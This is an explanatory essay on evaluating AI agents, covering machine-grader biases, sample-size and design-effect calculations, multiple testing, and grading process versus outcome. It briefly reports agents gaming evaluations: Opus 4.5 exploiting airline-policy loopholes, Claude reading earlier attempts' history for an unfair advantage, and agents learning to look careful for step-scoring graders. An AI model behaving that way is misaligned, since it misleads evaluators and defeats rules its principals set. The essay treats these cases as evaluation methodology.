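A harder test for a machine grader is detecting a fault added to good work. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model add one fault, such as an omission of evidence, to each of a set of research agents' runs and reports, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators confirmed that each of the 472 damaged versions contained the intended fault and that the original did not. A machine grader passed if it scored the original higher than the damaged version.

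No judge did well. The best results were 45.7% for reasoning faults, 54.5% for tool-use faults and 47.5% for faults in the final report. Claude Opus 4.7 got 53.0% for tool use but only 19.3% for reasoning.

Equal scores counted as failures, so a coin toss is the wrong benchmark for these figures, even though they look no better than chance. A judge that gave everything 4 out of 5 would score 0%. Qwen3-32B did score 0% on reasoning faults. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a judge preferred the damaged version and how often it saw no difference. The distinction matters because missed faults make a comparison less clear, while wrong preferences can reverse its result.

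Judges did better when they scored one step at a time. On reasoning faults, GPT-5.4 improved from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. Part of the gain may be arithmetical, because a fault lowers the score of a single step more than the score of a long run, so there are fewer ties. Even so, a mistake is more likely to affect the score when a machine scores each intermediate answer separately.

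Scoring whole runs or reports worked better for some faults that depend on context, such as drifting off topic. A judge that sees only B's delivery answer could miss that B spent the whole run on the wrong product.

The results from *Time to REFLECT* are compatible with ClawTrack's high correlations. A judge can agree with people about which turns are useful, yet overlook one bad step in an otherwise sound run. When two agents are both fairly good, they may differ mostly in such steps.

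### Two equally correct answers

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had language models compare pairs of answers to benchmark questions without showing them the answer key. In about 58% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so a model that had to choose between them had to do so on some basis other than correctness.

The researchers suspected that judges were reacting to repetition, which occurs when a model fails to stop after its answer and repeats itself. To test this, they took 500 pairs and added three copies of the question and answer to the end of one response. The judge, OpenAI's o3, originally preferred answer A 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when A contained the repetition and rose to 81% when B did.

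The effect came from pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. When only one was right, repetition made no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

The judge's bias against repetition was often helpful in this study because models that repeated themselves also tended to be less accurate. It would not help if A and B were both right about the price and A merely restated its answer. The judge showed this bias even though its instructions clearly asked which answer was more likely to be correct. The manager can allow ties, give the judge the reference answer and have it score each response separately. A program can also remove repeated endings from both agents' answers before grading.

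### Why a good ranking can still get A and B the wrong way round

Despite these quirks, Remeli and Hardt found that rankings based on the judges' choices closely matched rankings by accuracy, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on most benchmarks. But they had removed models so that any two differed in accuracy by at least one percentage point. They report that this had little effect on the correlation, which is unsurprising because rank correlation is not very sensitive to mistakes in ordering neighbours. If a judge ranks ten agents perfectly except for swapping the top two, the rank correlation is still 0.99, even though the judge is wrong about the only comparison that matters to someone choosing between those two.

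Human agreement also depends on which agents are in the test. Hwang and colleagues found that experts agreed substantially more when comparing only a strong, a middling and a weak agent than when the agents were close in quality. High agreement on a varied group is therefore weak evidence that experts would agree about two similar agents.

ClawTrack's top two process scores are 0.670 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.660 for Claude Opus 4.7. The 0.01 gap is a twentieth of one increment on the grading scale. A gap this small can still be meaningful, because random errors tend to cancel when scores are averaged over hundreds of runs. But averaging does not remove a grader's consistent preference for one model's style, and a preference that raised that model's average score by 0.01 would be enough to create the whole gap.

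The check against human graders couldn't have detected a bias the size of the gap. If turn scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, a correlation of 0.912 means the machine's scores would typically miss the human average by about 0.12. Over 50 turns, the average error would have a standard error of about 0.017, which is already larger than the gap. If those turns came from all 21 models in the study, there would be only two or three for each. Claude Opus 4.8 also graded its own work, and the correlation of 0.81 with other machine graders doesn't rule out a small preference for that work.

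### Using people to correct the machine

The manager can combine the two kinds of grader. A machine scores every intermediate answer, and people score a random subset without seeing the machine's scores. The differences on that subset show how far the machine is off for each agent:

corrected average = machine average on all answers + average of (human score − machine score) on the subset

Suppose each agent gives 500 answers and people score 100 from each:

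| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine average, 500 answers | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Human minus machine, 100 answers | −0.06 | +0.01 |
| Corrected average | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The machine grader scored A 0.04 higher than B, but its scores were too high for A and slightly too low for B. After correction, B leads by 0.03.

That lead is still uncertain. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.35 and the differences between human and machine scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 0.034, assuming the answers are independent. The manager can't conclude that B is better, but can no longer rely on the machine scores that favored A either. Including the machine scores still reduces the uncertainty, since the 200 human scores alone would give a standard error of about 0.049.

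The correction has to be separate for each agent, because a single correction would move A and B by the same amount and leave the gap at 0.04. The subset also has to be random. If people grade only the answers that look suspicious, the average difference will apply only to those answers. Anyone who uses the human scores to improve the machine's instructions needs a fresh random subset afterwards.

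This method corrects the machine scores towards the human scores, so any mistake the human graders share will remain. Having two people independently score part of the subset shows how consistent they are, though not whether they are right. If the differences between human and machine scores vary as much as the human scores themselves, the machine scores add nothing, and the manager may as well use the human scores alone.

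## How many tasks, runs and ratings does a comparison need?

An agent's answers are rarely independent of one another, although the standard error in the last example assumed they were. If A misunderstands what the manager wants from a task, all five of its answers may suffer, and the fifth wrong answer then adds little information to the first four. The number of answers the manager needs therefore depends on how they are grouped by task.

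### Counting independent observations

A graded comparison produces data on four levels. Each task has one or more runs, each run contains several answers, and each answer gets one or more ratings. Answers to the same task tend to be more alike than answers to different tasks, because some tasks are harder than others and some runs go wrong early.

Statisticians describe this likeness with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if answers from the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The design effect shows how much the grouping costs:

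design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers in each group. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. If any two answers to the same task have a correlation of 0.3, 500 answers from one agent could be worth very different amounts:

| Where the 500 answers come from | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
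|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, one answer each | 1 | 500 |
| 100 tasks, one run of five answers | 2.2 | 227 |
| 20 tasks, five runs of five answers | 8.2 | 61 |
| 4 tasks, 25 runs of five answers | 38.2 | 13 |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, since answers from different runs are usually less alike than answers from the same run. But design effects of this size do occur. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors that allow for grouping with ones that ignore it. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large, which implies a design effect of about 9. On RACE-H, another reading test, it made the standard error 1.10 times as large.

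Ignoring the problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small. A 95% confidence interval based on such an error would contain the true value only about 57–76% of the time. As a check, the paper also compares two samples from one model, where there is no real difference to find. The manager could run a similar check by repeatedly splitting A's tasks into random halves and comparing them. If the halves differ significantly in much more than 5% of the splits, the standard errors are too small.

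### The calculation for A and B

The power of a comparison is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a test at the 5% significance level. To compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, each agent then needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent observations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers a calculation of this type.

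A's intermediate answers are right 90% of the time and B's 70%, so

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.2² ≈ 59

Under the rule used earlier for the final summaries, A's recommendations are right 99.8% of the time and B's 96.7%. By the same formula, comparing them requires about 273 summaries from each agent, each from a separate run.

But the 59 answers have to be independent. With five answers per run and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the manager needs about 59 × 2.2 = 130 answers from each agent, or 26 runs. A correlation of 0.1 would reduce this to 17 runs, and 0.5 would increase it to 36.

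The figure of 273 runs for grading the summaries also assumed independent answers. With a correlation of 0.3, it rises to about 325 under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated answers. Grading the intermediate answers would therefore take about a twelfth as many runs as grading the summaries.

The formula is rough when a proportion is close to 100%. With 273 summaries each, A would usually get none or one wrong and B about nine. If A got none wrong, six mistakes by B would make the difference significant on an exact test, but if A got one wrong, B would have to make eight. A common correction raises the required sample sizes from 273 to about 338 and from 59 to about 72.

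A and B are also further apart than most agents that people would compare. If their answers were right 85% and 75% of the time, each agent would need about 247 independent answers, or 109 runs after the same design effect. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Strict scoring can increase it further, because one early mistake makes several later answers wrong, which raises the correlation between answers.

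### Giving both agents the same tasks

Some tasks are hard for everyone. If A happens to get more of them than B, A will look worse than it is. Giving both agents the same tasks removes this source of luck, and the standard error of the gap becomes

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two agents' scores across tasks. The more the agents agree about which tasks are hard, the more pairing helps. For two equally variable agents with a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by half. (Miller's worked example puts this saving at a third, but that seems to be an arithmetical slip.) If A's and B's average scores on each task have a correlation of 0.3, pairing reduces the 26 tasks to about 19. The usual adjustment for small samples would bring that back up to 21.

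The simplest analysis uses one number per task. If A averages 0.9 over the five supplier questions and B averages 0.6, the supplier task contributes a difference of 0.3. The manager then runs an ordinary paired test on the differences from all the tasks. This accounts for the grouping of answers within tasks, because each task counts once however many answers it contains.

Clustered standard errors have much the same effect but keep the individual answers in the data. They adjust the ordinary standard error for correlation between scores from the same task.

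A mixed-effects model instead describes each score as a sum:

score = overall average + agent effect + task effect + remaining variation

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains how mixed-effects models and clustered standard errors are related. The mixed-effects model uses a single figure for how much the groups vary, while clustered standard errors allow the correlation within each task to differ. This matters when some tasks have nearly identical sub-questions and others have varied ones.

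Mixed-effects models are most useful when the data are untidy, for example when graders have scored different numbers of answers, because the model can include an effect for each grader. It should also include a term for how much A's lead varies from task to task. Without this term, the model may treat five answers from one task as five independent pieces of evidence about the lead. If every task has the same five questions and the graders are evenly spread, analyzing one difference per task is enough.

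### Naming the main result in advance

A rubric with three criteria for each of five questions gives 15 comparisons between A and B. If the agents were equally good at everything and the 15 tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. A manager who reported only the most significant result could easily announce a difference that doesn't exist.

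In *CDTD-Agent* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 30 medical specialists rated diabetes advice from an agent, three general-purpose models and two physicians on eight qualities, such as safety and personalization. The researchers had not named a main outcome in advance, so they treated all eight as exploratory and corrected for the number of tests.

They used two corrections for multiple testing. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding. With 15 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/15, or 0.0033, the next below 0.05/14, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Zhang and colleagues used it for their 40 comparisons between the agent and each of its rivals.

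Corrections make real differences harder to detect, so it's better to choose one main result before the runs. For the supplier comparison, this could be average correctness over the five answers, with follow-through credit. The test of this main result needs no correction. The manager can apply Holm's method to the other scores and present them as secondary results.

### Testing whether two agents are equally good

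To claim that A and B differ only in their intermediate answers, the manager also has to show that their summaries are about equally good. The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the first checks whether A's lead is below 5 points and the second whether it is above −5. If both are significant, the difference lies within the margin.

Showing that a difference is too small to matter can take more data than detecting one. A's recommendations are really 3.1 points better than B's, which is only 1.9 points below the manager's 5-point limit. By the same kind of approximation as before, the manager would need about 564 summaries from each agent for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within the limit. With that many, an ordinary test would almost certainly also find A's summaries significantly better. The two results are compatible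 because a difference can be real and still be too small for the manager to care about.

Kassis tested whether a file about an expert improves a coding agent. Three runs of every combination of task, condition and expert produced 156 answers, but they came from only four tasks. Kassis averaged the answers within each task, which left the equivalence test with four independent observations per comparison, one difference for each task.

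Even so, the share of planted problems that the agent detected was equivalent within 10 percentage points in all six tests, and the 95% intervals ran from −4.9 to +5.9 points at the widest. Kassis chose the margin after seeing the first batch of results but before analysing the other two batches, which is weaker than choosing it at the outset.

With only four tasks, the result is weak evidence about other tasks. Scores could also rise by only 3 to 5 points before reaching the ceiling, so the test could rule out a ten-point loss but could not have shown a ten-point gain.

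Kassis also had language models choose the better advice from pairs of answers. The agent with the file won between 39% and 53% of the main judge's votes against each of three alternatives, and none of these results was significant. But with 32 pairs per comparison, the test had 80% power only if the true share was around 68–72%, so it could easily have missed a modest preference for either side. The share of problems detected also showed no significant difference, but only that measure passed an equivalence test, so which advice was better remains open.

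### Running the same task again

The same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four agents that searched the medical literature to answer 65 clinical questions. Each agent attempted every question three times, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 against a rubric. The last column shows the share of questions on which all three attempts scored at least 0.6.

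| Agent | Average score | All three attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| muse-glimmer | 0.895 | 83% |
| nemotron-3.5-super | 0.888 | 89% |
| qwen3.8 | 0.876 | 80% |
| ornith-1.5 | 0.839 | 71% |

Gumus compared agents on 65 questions from 50 medical reviews and grouped questions from the same review in the analysis. Gumus had decided to rank two agents only if their average scores differed by at least 0.07, the smallest difference the design could reliably detect. The largest difference was 0.056, so no pair met the threshold. The agents differed much more in how consistently they passed, and the one with the highest average was not the most consistent.

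Part of this contrast is arithmetic. If attempts are independent, an agent that passes 96% of single attempts passes all three 89% of the time, and one that passes 89% of single attempts passes all three about 71% of the time. The gap grows from 7 points to 18 without any new information about the agents. The top two agents on consistency also differ by about four questions, and Gumus gives no confidence intervals for the consistency scores. The scores may change too, because physicians have not yet graded any answers and a second language model was stricter about irrelevant sources, which was enough to let three pairs be ranked.

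Consistency is still worth measuring, because the manager will normally run an agent once and act on what it reports. In a harder version of the test, 42 runs by three of the agents hit a limit of 40 messages before giving an answer. When Gumus repeated those tasks with a higher limit, 15 of the 42 finished within the original 40 messages, so with only one attempt per task, many of those scores would have depended on luck.

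The Spearman–Brown formula shows how quickly repeated runs reduce this kind of luck. If a single run has reliability r, the average of k runs has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the setups tested. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) estimates it at 0.39 for one run and 0.76 for the average of five, and calculates that reaching 0.8 takes about six runs. Two agents as close as A and B may need more, because reliability is lower when the setups are more alike.

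Repeating a task doesn't reduce the luck in choosing it. If the manager happened to pick tasks that suit A, running each one a hundred times would only measure that advantage more precisely. Miller gives an example where a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance of the average score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

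*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models editing code, ran each of 36 tasks 13 times per condition. Its main tests compare the two conditions task by task for each model, so each test uses 36 differences rather than 468 runs per condition. If runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 12 × 0.3 = 4.6, and 13 runs of a task would provide about as much information as three independent observations.

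### What grading costs

Expert grading is slow. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, report that 200 assessments took more than 120 hours, or at least 36 minutes each. Five specialists assessed every summary, so the 200 assessments covered only 40 summaries, four for each of ten questions. Grading therefore took at least three hours of expert time per summary and 12 hours per question.

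In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), three engineers each compared 40 pairs of evaluation plans and programs. Each comparison took 68 minutes on average, or 136 hours in all, plus a two-hour training session for each engineer. These times are only a rough guide to how long grading agents' answers would take, because the engineers were judging ways of testing agents and had to read source code.

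Checking one price against three invoices should be much quicker. If each check takes ten minutes, grading A's and B's answers from 26 runs each would take about 43 hours. The manager should time a few practice answers before relying on an estimate like this.

### Spending a fixed budget

More tasks, more runs, more answers per run and more graders all reduce uncertainty, but by different amounts. With T tasks, R runs of each task per agent, S answers per run and G graders per answer, the variance of the gap between two agents is roughly

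task/T + run/(T × R) + answer/(T × R × S) + grading/(T × R × S × G)

The four words stand for the variation in A's lead from task to task, the chance variation between runs, the variation between answers within a run, and the variation between ratings of the same answer. Suppose they are 0.05, 0.04, 0.21 and 0.10. The first three add up to the 0.30 in the calculation for A and B and give the same correlation of 0.3, but the fourth is a guess.

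The manager starts with 8 tasks, one run of each, five answers per run and one grader per answer, which makes 40 ratings per agent. There is enough money to triple the number of ratings.

| What the manager triples | Design for each agent | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 tasks, 1 run, 5 answers, 1 grader | 13.8 points |
| Graders | 8 tasks, 1 run, 5 answers, 3 graders | 13.2 points |
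| Answers per run | 8 tasks, 1 run, 15 answers, 1 grader | 11.8 points |
| Runs | 8 tasks, 3 runs, 5 answers, 1 grader | 10.2 points |
| Tasks | 24 tasks, 1 run, 5 answers, 1 grader | 8.0 points |

Adding tasks helps the most because T divides every term in the formula. Adding graders reduces only the last term, so it helps the least. Detecting a 20-point gap with 80% power requires a standard error of about 7.1 points, which takes 30 tasks. The earlier calculation, which assumed that graders never made mistakes, gave 26.

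Extra graders are more valuable when they disagree a lot. In the diabetes study, the reliability of diagnosis ratings was only 0.045 for a single specialist but 0.585 for the average of all 30. However, the specialists all read the same advice about one patient, and each AI system had produced only one answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using 30 graders did not add any cases. The average ratings are a fairly steady measure of those particular texts, but very little evidence of how the agent would do with the next patient.

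The formula also treats grading errors as random, although some graders are consistently harsh. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human ratings of an AI agent that conducts interviews. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on average. If the harsher of two such reviewers scored 60% of B's answers and only 40% of A's, B would appear 0.16 standard deviations worse even if the agents were equally good. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions wouldn't reduce this bias.

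If each grader scores equal numbers of answers from both agents, a grader's general harshness cancels out of the gap between A and B. This requires no extra ratings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, distinguishes errors that change the order of the answers from errors that raise or lower every score. With equal numbers, harshness is the second kind of error. It would still affect whether an agent reaches a pass mark.

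New tasks are the best use of a rating, but they aren't free. Someone has to collect the files, write the sub-questions and work out the correct answers. A standard formula for the best number of answers per task is

√[(cost of a task / cost of an answer) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

If preparing a task takes two hours, grading one question for both agents takes 20 minutes, and the correlation is 0.3, the best number of questions per task is √(6 × 2.33), or about 3.7. The manager's five sub-questions are close to that. If each task took a whole day to prepare, seven or eight questions would make sense.

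For A and B, a reasonable plan would be 30 tasks, one run of each per agent and one grader per answer. That makes 300 ratings, or 50 hours at ten minutes each. Having a second person grade a random fifth of the answers would add ten hours and show how much the graders disagree. Repeating ten of the tasks twice more would give a first idea of consistency, but would add 200 ratings if people grade every answer. The manager could avoid most of those extra ratings by having a program check the prices and dates in the repeated runs.

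All of these numbers depend on a correlation that the manager has so far only guessed. A pilot with five or six tasks gives a rough estimate of the correlation and of how long grading takes. The manager can then recalculate the number of tasks from how much the pilot scores vary, ignoring which agent is ahead. A lead over so few tasks is mostly luck, and planning around it would make the full comparison too small.

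## When is it better to grade only the final output?

Grading the intermediate answers from 30 tasks would take about 50 hours. Grading only the recommendations would take much less time and would let each agent work in its own way.

In its guide to evaluating agents, Anthropic warns against checking that an agent made specific tool calls in a particular order. Its engineers found such tests brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches the test designers did not expect. They conclude that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

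That is only a default. The same guide recommends partial credit, since a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but never issues the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. One of its sample tests requires three tool calls: verifying the customer's identity, processing the refund and sending a confirmation. Anthropic also doesn't take scores at face value until someone has read some of the trajectories.

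### The booking that Opus 4.5 "failed"

The guide's best-known example is a customer-service task from tau2-bench that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 failed because it found what the company considers a better solution. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, a customer wanted to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy forbids, and the test expected the agent to refuse. But the policy let customers upgrade their cabin and change flights in higher cabins, so the agent's solution was to upgrade the booking first and then change the flight.

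A check on results can be just as narrow as a check on steps, and the test that rejected the solution was a check on results. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists five kinds of check that a task can use, one of which looks for particular actions. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the airline tasks use only two of the others: whether the database ends in the expected state, and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. The agent probably failed because the database contained a changed booking.

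It is also debatable whether the solution was better. The customer gets the new flight but pays more, and the agent bypasses a restriction the airline meant to enforce. In the model's system card, a report on its testing, Anthropic says that the agent followed the letter of the policy but not its spirit. Anthropic also describes a second loophole, in which the agent cancelled the booking and made a new one. Anthropic could identify these loopholes because it read the model's reasoning. An evaluator who saw only the final database might not have known whether the agent had found a loophole or overlooked the rule.

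### Intermediate answers and prescribed steps

An agent could answer the question "What does the firm pay per fitting now?" from invoices, bank payments or the accounting system. A rule such as "open the invoices, then the contract, then the new offer" would penalise an agent for opening the contract first. Anthropic's warning applies mainly to rules like this, which prescribe a sequence. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) uses subgoals such as "Agent should enable Wifi", which require a result without prescribing a sequence.

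Mohammadi shows that grading against a prescribed sequence can be misleading. One extra rule required the support agent to follow a reference script's order of steps. It caught all 50 faults of one type and flagged none of the correct runs, but those runs came from the same script. When a language model did the work, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other checks. Most of these had handed the case to a person more than once, which is a minor fault. A looser rule that allowed extra steps still flagged 17 runs for never checking eligibility.

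Rubrics for intermediate answers can accidentally require one particular method. The sample criterion for the current price gives full marks for using current invoices, so an agent that used bank payments might lose a point. "Current invoices or another record of what the firm paid" would be fairer. Listing several acceptable methods helps, but the list may still omit one. *AgentLens* builds its reference from at least five successful runs of each task, yet 15 of the 122 successes it labelled "lucky" had used a valid alternative approach.

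The rubric should also give credit for explaining why a question no longer matters, for example because the new supplier is close to bankruptcy.

### Users receive the result

A customer who asks for a refund wants the money and doesn't care how many records the agent searched. Likewise, if A and B give equally good recommendations, the manager may see no reason to pay more for A because its intermediate work is better.

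Grading the steps may also add little to a ranking. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 349 mapping tasks, such as calculating how much of the area around each census tract consists of parks. A program compared the output files with the correct ones, and the researchers also measured how closely the agents' operations matched those in a reference solution. Across the six models, this second measure correlated at 0.99 with the success rate. But the success rates ranged from 12% to 33%, so we can infer little from the correlation about two agents with nearly equal results.

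One reply is that the firm may use the intermediate answers too. A wrong price could end up in next year's budget even if it doesn't change the recommendation. The manager is also buying the agent's future work, and won't know for a year whether the recommendation was good.

It is better to grade only the final output when a firm uses only the result, can check it reliably and expects future tasks to be similar. If an agent's map files are always correct, for example, the firm has little reason to grade how the agent made them.

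Step scores also cannot replace a check of the final text. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the final reply in 50 otherwise correct runs. One promise was that a courier would collect the item the next day, and a customer who waited at home for the courier would notice the error. A language model instructed to check every step caught one of the four promises in all eight runs that contained it, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs.

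### Agents that show less of their work

An agent that writes only "$4.50" may have done the same work as one that writes a page about its invoices, but graders have less to give it credit for. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses the term "trajectory-length bias" for a preference for longer records regardless of their value. It tests for this bias by adding redundant steps to a run and checking whether the judge prefers the longer version. The manager could test the graders the same way with a few practice answers.

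The direction of the length bias varies by model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested responses rather than trajectories and found that three language models tended to prefer padded versions, Claude tended to prefer shorter ones and GPT-4o had almost no preference. When only the longer response was complete, all of them chose it at least 88% of the time.

Giving both agents the same short form removes much of this problem. Grading the record of tool calls, as Flynt does, also gives credit to an agent that opens the right document without mentioning it, but it misses any calculation the model did without a tool.

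The form may also change how an agent works. Having to state each price might make B check prices it would normally guess. Its scores would then overstate how well it works without the form. To find out, the manager can run some tasks without the form and see whether B's recommendations get worse.

### Agents trained on step scores

If developers train an agent to get high scores on its intermediate steps, it may learn to write steps that only look careful. For example, an agent can learn to cite invoices more easily than it can learn to read them properly, and a hurried grader may not notice the difference.

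Step scores can nevertheless improve results. In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with criteria that a language model wrote after comparing better and worse attempts at the same question. They kept a criterion only while it distinguished between attempts and its scores tracked the correctness of the final answers. Average accuracy on four sets of questions, as judged by a language model, rose by up to 4.2 percentage points compared with training on results alone. For the agent with that largest gain, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by only 1.8 points over the best alternative.

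The better answers suggest that the agents learned something useful, but they don't show that every high-scoring step was sound. Liu and colleagues also had to keep replacing criteria as the agents changed, so a fixed rubric would probably become less useful during training.

Agents can also exploit tests that grade results. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts. Someone who saw only the final score would have mistaken this for ability.

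The manager is comparing finished agents, so the main risk is that a developer has already trained one of them on a similar rubric. The manager can reduce this risk somewhat by keeping the rubric private and checking answers against the firm's own files. An agent can learn to sound well sourced more easily than it can fake a price that has to match the invoices. If the manager uses the scores to improve an agent's instructions, the next comparison needs new tasks.

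### When a program can check the outcome

Outcome-only grading is most attractive when a program can do it. Distinguishing A from B by their recommendations takes roughly 300 runs of each agent, compared with 26 when grading intermediate answers. But a program could check all 600 outcomes with almost no human work, whereas people would need about 43 hours to grade the intermediate answers. Grading only outcomes could easily be cheaper overall if the agents are cheap to run.

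Software can also record costs automatically. In *DetourBench* (2026), all five models solved eight of the 25 tasks on every attempt, but they differed in cost. If A and B always succeed, the manager might choose the cheaper one.

However, grading by program is only as reliable as the tests it uses. In *AgentLens*, 41 of the 122 "lucky" successes were partial fixes that passed because the tests had gaps.

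Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, asked coding agents to write tests that would detect a known bug. Of the agents' tests, 722 ran and failed on the faulty code, as they should. A useful test must also pass once someone fixes the bug and keep failing after an unrelated change, and only 208 of the 722 did both.

### When the output is a report

A final summary gives the manager a set of claims, and its value depends largely on whether they are true. Because the summary isn't itself an outcome, the argument for grading results doesn't automatically favour grading it.

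For research agents, Anthropic suggests checking whether the report covers the key facts and whether its sources are authoritative and support its claims. This is close to grading intermediate answers, except that it covers only the claims in the final report. If the report states both prices, the exit fee, the delivery records and the source of each, grading it carefully may be enough. A one-paragraph recommendation leaves out too much to be graded this way.

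Grading only the report also makes sense when the firm wants the writing itself, as with a summary for customers, though someone should still check the facts.

### Choosing a measure by purpose

| Purpose | If a program can check the outcome | If the output is an open-ended report |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product | Outcome and cost over many runs | Intermediate answers and the report, scored separately |
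| Diagnosing a fault | Outcome to find failures, then their trajectories | Intermediate answers, then the trajectories behind the wrong ones |
| Predicting performance on harder tasks | Outcomes on harder tasks, or intermediate answers if there are none | Intermediate answers |
| Checking compliance with rules | Record of actions, as well as the outcome | Record of actions, as well as the report |

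A success rate shows that runs failed, but not why. Pothuri and colleagues examined 1,381 failed runs and found that 28% lacked a required operation, 18% performed operations in the wrong order, and only 8% had an error in a parameter or formula. A developer would therefore probably start with the agents' planning. But 14% of the failed runs performed every required operation in a valid order, with no visible cause for the wrong result, so a list of tool calls isn't always enough to explain a failure.

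Intermediate answers could plausibly help predict performance on harder tasks, but this use is less well tested. Both agents' recommendations are now nearly always right, but if harder tasks required all five answers to be right, A would succeed on 59% of them and B on 17%. This assumes that each answer stays as accurate as before, which is unlikely if the questions are harder too. Trying the agents on a few harder tasks would be more direct.

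Yan and colleagues tested whether scoring agents' work helps predict which of their tests are useful. A statistical model that used only the visible result and the cost of the run ranked a useful test above a useless one about 83% of the time. Adding scores from any of four smaller language models made no clear difference. Scores from the largest, Qwen3-32B, raised the figure by 5 percentage points, but simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its test, provided most of the same gain.

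The scores helped more when the visible result revealed little. Among the 722 tests that failed on the faulty code, 42% of those with above-median scores were useful, compared with 17% of the rest. This supports grading the work when outcomes look alike. But 91% of the useful tests came from two software projects, and the researchers used the scores to predict a hidden property of the same output, not success on harder tasks.

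Checking compliance requires the record of actions because a violation may not show in the result, as with the refunds issued without an eligibility check in Mohammadi's support desk. Requiring a particular step is reasonable here because the firm's own policy requires it. But the check should cover only the policy's written requirements, and those must match what the firm intends. When Anthropic reworded the airline's policy to rule out every route to a changed flight, Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or measure compliance.

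### Reporting both scores

The manager can report process and result separately by counting how many runs fall into each combination. *AgentLens* provides real figures for coding agents:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good process | 1,014 | 373 |
| Bad process | 122 | 306 |

A good result here means the code passed its tests. The process cut-off differs between the two columns, at 37 points for successes and 40 for failures, because the original score includes ten points for passing. An evaluator designing a new score should leave the result out of the process score and use one cut-off, fixed in advance.

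The 373 runs with a good process and a bad result may have needed only a small correction. Chance can also affect the result. *Divergent Paths* (2026) examined agents that diagnose simulated patients and had them repeat only the final diagnosis from the same history. In 17–34% of runs, depending on the model, the same history led to both right and wrong diagnoses. Such an agent may have gathered its evidence well, but its job also includes drawing a conclusion from that evidence.

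For A and B, suppose a good process means getting at least four of the five intermediate answers right. On the earlier assumptions, 100 questions would give roughly:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good process | A: 92, B: 53 | A: 0, B: 0 |
| Bad process | A: 8, B: 44 | A: 0, B: 3 |

Averaging B's 97 good results and 53 good processes gives 75. An agent with 53 good results and 97 good processes would also score 75, but the manager would worry about it for quite different reasons.

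The result score and the process score must come from the same runs. *EvoProbe* (2026) averages results over all of an agent's runs but takes the process score from a single run, the best successful one if there is any. If an agent succeeded once in ten attempts, its process score would come from that one success.

Hiding the result from whoever scores the process guards against outcome bias, and it also keeps the scores from repeating information the evaluator already has. When Yan and colleagues told Qwen3-32B the visible result, its scores ranked a useful test above a useless one 83% of the time, up from 73%. The scores seemed better, but they partly repeated the result the model had been given.

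Finally, the table should count all runs, including failures, because an agent that looks more careful among its successes may still produce fewer successes with a good process. In *AgentLens*, GPT-4o passed 34.9% of its runs and Opus 4.6 passed 77.3%. Of those successes, 4.1% of GPT-4o's and 18.7% of Opus 4.6's were lucky. Out of 100 attempts, GPT-4o would therefore produce about 33 successes with a good process and Opus 4.6 about 63.
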